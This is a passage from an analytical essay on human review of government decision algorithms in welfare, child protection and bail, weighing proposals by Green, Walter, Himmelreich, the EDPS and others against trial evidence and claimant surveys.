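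The ministry also has a standard for automated decisions that requires it to add "substantial human involvement" to any process whose unintended bias it can't remove or sufficiently reduce. This assumes that people will reduce the bias. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did narrow the racial gap that their tool alone would have produced, but gaps grew in Kentucky's bail courts, where judges could override the algorithm. The ministry would have to measure the effect in its own offices to know whether human involvement was reducing bias there.

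### Proof before adoption

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills, and argues that most of the effort to require human oversight is misdirected. Policymakers permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Green argues that this condition makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about algorithms that agencies should perhaps not use at all and lets suppliers and managers shift the blame for errors onto the junior official who accepted the algorithm's output.

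Green would allow agencies to use algorithms, but not to let them decide alone. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or doesn't suit the decision would fail even if the agency offered to add more reviewers.

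The diagnosis depends on the claim that reviewers usually can't oversee algorithms effectively. The diagnosis would be wrong if ordinary caseworkers in a range of agencies corrected more errors than they added, and the child-protection results show that some workers can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Such results would weaken the proposal less, because an agency that had them could submit them as its evidence. The proposal would fail if algorithms that had passed the proposed review caused as many wrongful denials as those that hadn't.

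A public review also has to be genuine. New Zealand's ministry published an account of its bill, including the Privacy Commissioner's continuing concern about such a broad power. But parliament passed the bill without select committee hearings or public submissions, according to a critical account from Blueprint for Free Speech. *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* also criticizes redactions in the official impact assessment.

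Requiring agencies to prove that human review works can also harm claimants. Suppose that caseworkers alone get 20 claims in 100 wrong, a new algorithm alone gets 5 wrong, and caseworkers who review its recommendations get 8 wrong. Review adds 3 errors per 100 claims to the algorithm's total, but the new system with review still makes 12 fewer errors than caseworkers alone. If the agency has to keep the old system because it can't show that review works, claimants face those 12 additional errors.

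Johannes Walter, the Mannheim researcher whose experiment found that explaining the algorithm did not improve people's estimates, proposed a more specific requirement while the AI Act was still a draft. He wrote in The Parliament Magazine that the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems should include randomised trials of whether and how people can oversee them. He added that nobody should use a system in its existing form if it had biases that oversight couldn't prevent. The final Article 14 doesn't require randomised trials of oversight.

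Trials of this kind are feasible, as the one in Colorado's child-protection service shows, but they have to be large or use planted errors. If an algorithm is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a trial needs 5,000 claims with known answers to include 100 of its mistakes. Walter's proposal also relies on reviewers behaving in daily work roughly as they did in the trial. They may not, because the supplier usually runs the assessment before sale, whereas the reviewers work for the agency, perhaps with a backlog and a different mix of claims. If audits a year later found that reviewers' correction rates bore little relation to those in the trials, passing a trial would be weak evidence that reviewers correct errors in daily work.

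### Binding reviewers to the algorithm

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that in some situations people should not be able to override the algorithm, because they mistake hard cases for easy ones and ignore its advice just when following it would help them most. In his view, reviewers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the algorithm. If they don't, other people are permitted to make that commitment for them.

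Reviewers misjudge when they need to be careful, so telling them to be careful is a poor answer to this argument. A reviewer who is sure that an ordinary bonus counts as back pay, for example, sees no reason to look up the rule.

Requiring reviewers to follow the algorithm reduces errors whenever more than half of their overrides would have been wrong, though the algorithm's own errors remain. It also stops reviewers from favouring claimants they sympathise with, but it does not correct any bias in the algorithm.

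The argument holds only if people misjudge which cases are hard and the algorithm does better than they do on those cases. The Los Angeles caseworkers fit the pattern, since they rejected many correct suggestions on questions they could barely answer unaided, but nobody asked them which questions they found hard. An agency could test whether reviewers misjudge difficulty by having them rate each case before they see the recommendation, then comparing their ratings and overrides with the known answers. If the overrides were mostly right even in cases that reviewers had wrongly rated as easy, there would be no reason to bind the reviewers.

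The second claim fails when the algorithm lacks information that the reviewer has. Carol Dunne's benefit claim looks like a simple refusal on the wage totals, and a reviewer bound by the algorithm would have to refuse her even after opening the scanned payslip. In the Colorado child-protection trial, teams that were free to depart from the score achieved most of their gains in complicated cases. Binding all the bail judges to the algorithm would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the 10% who outperformed it.

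Binding reviewers also removes a chance to notice that the program has gone wrong, as Michigan's unemployment system did when it made fraud findings without staff. An agency that binds its reviewers would need another check, such as having auditors who haven't seen the recommendations review a random sample of claims. It would also need to stop binding reviewers if the auditors found too many errors.

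In the EU, a general commitment to defer to the algorithm would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to override a high-risk system in any particular situation. It would also make the decisions effectively automated, so under the GDPR the agency would need a law authorising them.

### Sending reviewers the cases that need them

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, wants to keep reviewers but change their working conditions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, though this is not a legal interpretation. By that definition, reviewers who add as many errors as they remove don't provide effective oversight of accuracy, even if they read every file.

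Among other things, it recommends that a system detect cases it can't handle and pass them to a person. Its example is a welfare program that finds a conflict between someone's income records and the income they declared. The program should also show a confidence level for its other outputs and explain how it reached them.

Whether this reduces errors depends on how well the program can identify which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong. The reviewer who raised errors from 100 to 122 per 1,000 claims did so by correcting half of the wrong recommendations and overturning 8 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose this reviewer now sees only the 100 claims that the program rates as least certain, and the two rates stay the same.

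| Claims the reviewer sees | Wrong recommendations among them | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 72 | 122 |
| 100, chosen well | 50 | 25 | 4 | 79 |
| 100, chosen no better than at random | 10 | 5 | 7 | 102 |

A reviewer who does more harm than good across all cases can be useful if the right ones are selected for review. The two rates might change in practice, because uncertain cases are often harder for people too. A program can also report high confidence in a wrong decision. The one that refused Dunne had no basis for flagging the case as uncertain, because it couldn't read the document that contradicted its total. If an audit found that errors were no more common among the cases a program passed to reviewers than among the rest, the selection would be nearly worthless.

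The EDPS also argues that reviewers need real authority, since they may be afraid to override a recommendation that later proves correct. Its example is the algorithm that a British exams regulator used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Reviewers need authority to correct anything, but judges have plenty of it, and most of those in the bail study used it badly. A trial could protect some caseworkers from blame for their overrides to test whether more authority helps. If most of the extra overrides were wrong, fear of blame had been preventing more errors than it caused.

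The EDPS wants agencies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is making the decisions, and to oversee it accordingly. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but it gives agencies a practical duty without anyone having to decide whether Article 22 applies.

### People involved from the start

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think that agencies involve people too late. In their 2025 guide, published by the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, they first recommend asking whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. If it is, they say people, including current recipients of the benefit, should take part in buying, designing, running and retiring it. They also recommend that agencies pay for enough staff, build screens that show reviewers the relevant information in time, and keep training reviewers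 to challenge the algorithm.

The best argument for involving recipients early is that some errors are much easier to prevent than to correct. A recipient who once lost money over back pay might ask about it at a design meeting. If designers then added a missing exemption, reviewers would not have to catch the error claim by claim.

This is plausible, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that existing research doesn't settle which techniques work in benefits programs or what the training should contain. They also cite Green to support their claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although his paper argues that people can't reliably provide that oversight. The obvious test would be to compare programs designed with and without recipients. If both kinds produced similar numbers of wrongful denials, involving recipients early might still be fair to them, but it wouldn't have made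 the decisions more accurate.

### Reasons for a reviewer besides accuracy

Someone might want a person to decide their claim even if the person made slightly more mistakes than an algorithm. A claimant can explain herself to a caseworker and get a reply. She can also ask who refused her and why, and expect that official to defend the decision. A caseworker can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Green has doubts about oversight but takes these reasons seriously. He cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

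These are good reasons to involve a person, but many forms of review don't satisfy them. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a file and never contacts the claimant hasn't heard her. Making a named official answer for a score is little use if nobody has explained the score to him. An agency that wants claimants to be heard could offer them a conversation before it refuses or stops a payment. That would probably help them more than having someone approve every recommendation.

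The argument about unusual circumstances also depends on reviewers in fact noticing such circumstances and making exceptions evenly. If caseworkers saw the same hardship in different claimants but made exceptions mostly for one group, discretion would produce favouritism as well as flexibility.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK. In two of the three studies, participants rated their preference between a public servant and an AI program on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, American participants would accept a wrongful rejection rate 2.4 percentage points higher for each week saved, and British participants 5 points higher.

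Claimants were modestly less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did. An agency that sets policy by a general opinion poll could misjudge what claimants want, which supports the case for consulting them directly.

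Accuracy doesn't explain all of this reluctance. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants still slightly preferred the public servant, with an average of 45.4. Telling some of them that they could appeal against an unfair rejection didn't detectably change their preferences, even though they believed it. Claimants may therefore see an appeal as a poor substitute for having a person decide in the first place.

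Dong and colleagues offered people a choice between an official and an AI, but did not offer human-in-the-loop review, in which an official checks the AI's recommendation. Claimants might value such review almost as much as a decision made by an official alone, or they might regard the check as a formality. A further study could include this option and tell participants how often reviewing officials correct the AI's mistakes.
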